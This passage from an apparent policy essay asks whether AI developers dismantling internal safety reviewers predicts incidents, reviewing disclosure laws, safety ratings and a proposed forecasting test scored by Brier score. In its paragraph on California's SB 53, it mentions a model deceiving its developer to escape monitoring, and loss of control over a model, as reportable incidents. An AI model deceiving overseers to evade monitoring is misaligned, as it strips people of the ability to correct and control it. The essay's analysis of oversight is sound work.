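| OpenAI closes Superalignment, May 2024 | Doubtful, since it was mainly a research team | Yes, from Jan Leike, about priorities and computing power | How much computing power the team received, and whether it could delay a release |
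| Meta cuts risk reviewers, October 2025 | Possibly, for new features in its apps | None known | Which reviews ended, who could block a feature, and whether any reviewer protested internally |
| OpenAI moves safety into research, by July 10, 2026 | Doubtful, since safety had reported to a research leader before | None known from its staff | Whether safety staff could delay a launch before and after, and who set their budget and pay |

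None of these events clearly qualifies. Leike's objection is well documented, but closing a research team is different from removing a reviewer who can say no. Meta more obviously cut the number of people checking the work, but those reviewers dealt with apps, whereas its August incident happened in a contractor's test of a model. At OpenAI in July 2026, the people who knew most about the change may have objected to it or welcomed it.

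Most of the missing facts are simple. A company could state in one paragraph who was able to stop a release or a test last month, who can now, and who decides that person's pay. Britain's nuclear operators must record much more in their baselines.

### What the disclosure rules reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. This could reveal that a safety team had lost authority, but only if the framework described that authority. A developer with a vague framework can reorganize in almost any way without materially changing it.

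SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could dispute. The reports go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 also protects employees with safety duties who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These protections may lead to more recorded objections, though outsiders may not see them.

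New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. It also requires them to register with the state and disclose their owners. This should create an official record of mergers and large share sales, the changes outsiders already know most about. Illinois's SB 315 would help with the narrower sign only to the extent that it makes developers reveal who can stop a test or a release.

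The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more relevant topics. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, to give the people responsible adequate resources and to arrange some independent assurance for the board. They have to explain these arrangements to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. Meta refused to sign the code.

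In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord can't be enforced in court. OpenAI already had a board committee before the attack, so the auditor is the more interesting addition. An auditor who compared reporting lines from year to year and published the differences would supply most of the information missing from the table.

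Officials with legal powers currently learn far more than the public does. If the figures in California's complaint are right, investigators heard about at least 53 incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. Even so, the state says the true extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced that a coalition of 15 states has demanded more information.

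Published safety ratings assess how AI developers are organized, but mostly not how their organization has changed. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers partly on governance, including their legal form and whistleblowing policies. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk, including their governance. Both describe arrangements at the time of the rating. A company that has just lost a good safety department can therefore receive the same grade as one that never had such a department, although the first may be going through a much more dangerous transition.

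An OECD incident monitor logged the breakup of OpenAI's Preparedness team. Its entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), describes the breakup as a possible source of future harm. But the monitor generates such text automatically, and the OECD warns people not to treat it as an official view. The entry would be more useful if somebody later checked whether the harm followed.

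### Predictions that could be scored

Someone could test the indicator properly by recording each structural change before anyone knows what follows. This would require little more than a public spreadsheet and time to wait for the outcomes.

1. Choose the developers in advance and keep them on the list whatever happens. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would be a reasonable start.
2. Record every structural change within 30 days of its becoming public. Note whether a check weakened, what the evidence is, and whether anyone who knew the work objected by name.
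3. At the start of each quarter, have one forecaster estimate each developer's chance of a serious incident without using the structural record. Have a second forecaster make the same estimate with it.
4. Define a serious incident beforehand, for example unauthorized access to an outside organization that the organization or the developer confirms.
5. Wait at least six months after the quarter ends, because developers find some incidents late. Then have someone who has not seen the structural record decide which ones count.
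6. Compare the two forecasters' scores.

The Brier score is a standard way to compare forecasts. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the first forecaster gives a developer a 30 percent chance of an incident, while the second, who knows the developer has just removed a check, gives 45 percent. If the incident happens, the first scores 0.49 and the second about 0.30. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.09 and the second about 0.20. Over many such cases, the second forecaster has the better average score only if incidents follow more than 37.5 percent of the time.

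Five developers would provide only 20 forecasts a year, and in most quarters no check would disappear, so it could easily take five years to learn anything. The forecasts are also not independent, so a contractor's mistake that affects three developers should count once. If incidents become so common that predicting one is trivial, the forecasters should predict something harder, such as whether a developer will take more than a month to notice an incident, since noticing problems is much of what an independent check is for.

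The spreadsheet should also include changes that should have no effect on incidents, such as a new head of sales. If those predict incidents as well as the loss of a safety reviewer does, the forecasters have probably found only that busy, fast-growing companies both reorganize more and have more incidents. Differences in how thoroughly developers search for incidents could also mislead the forecasters. Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs added three incidents to the record, and a developer that searched nothing would add none. Each forecast should therefore record how thoroughly the developer searches, so that a company doesn't appear safer just because it searches less.
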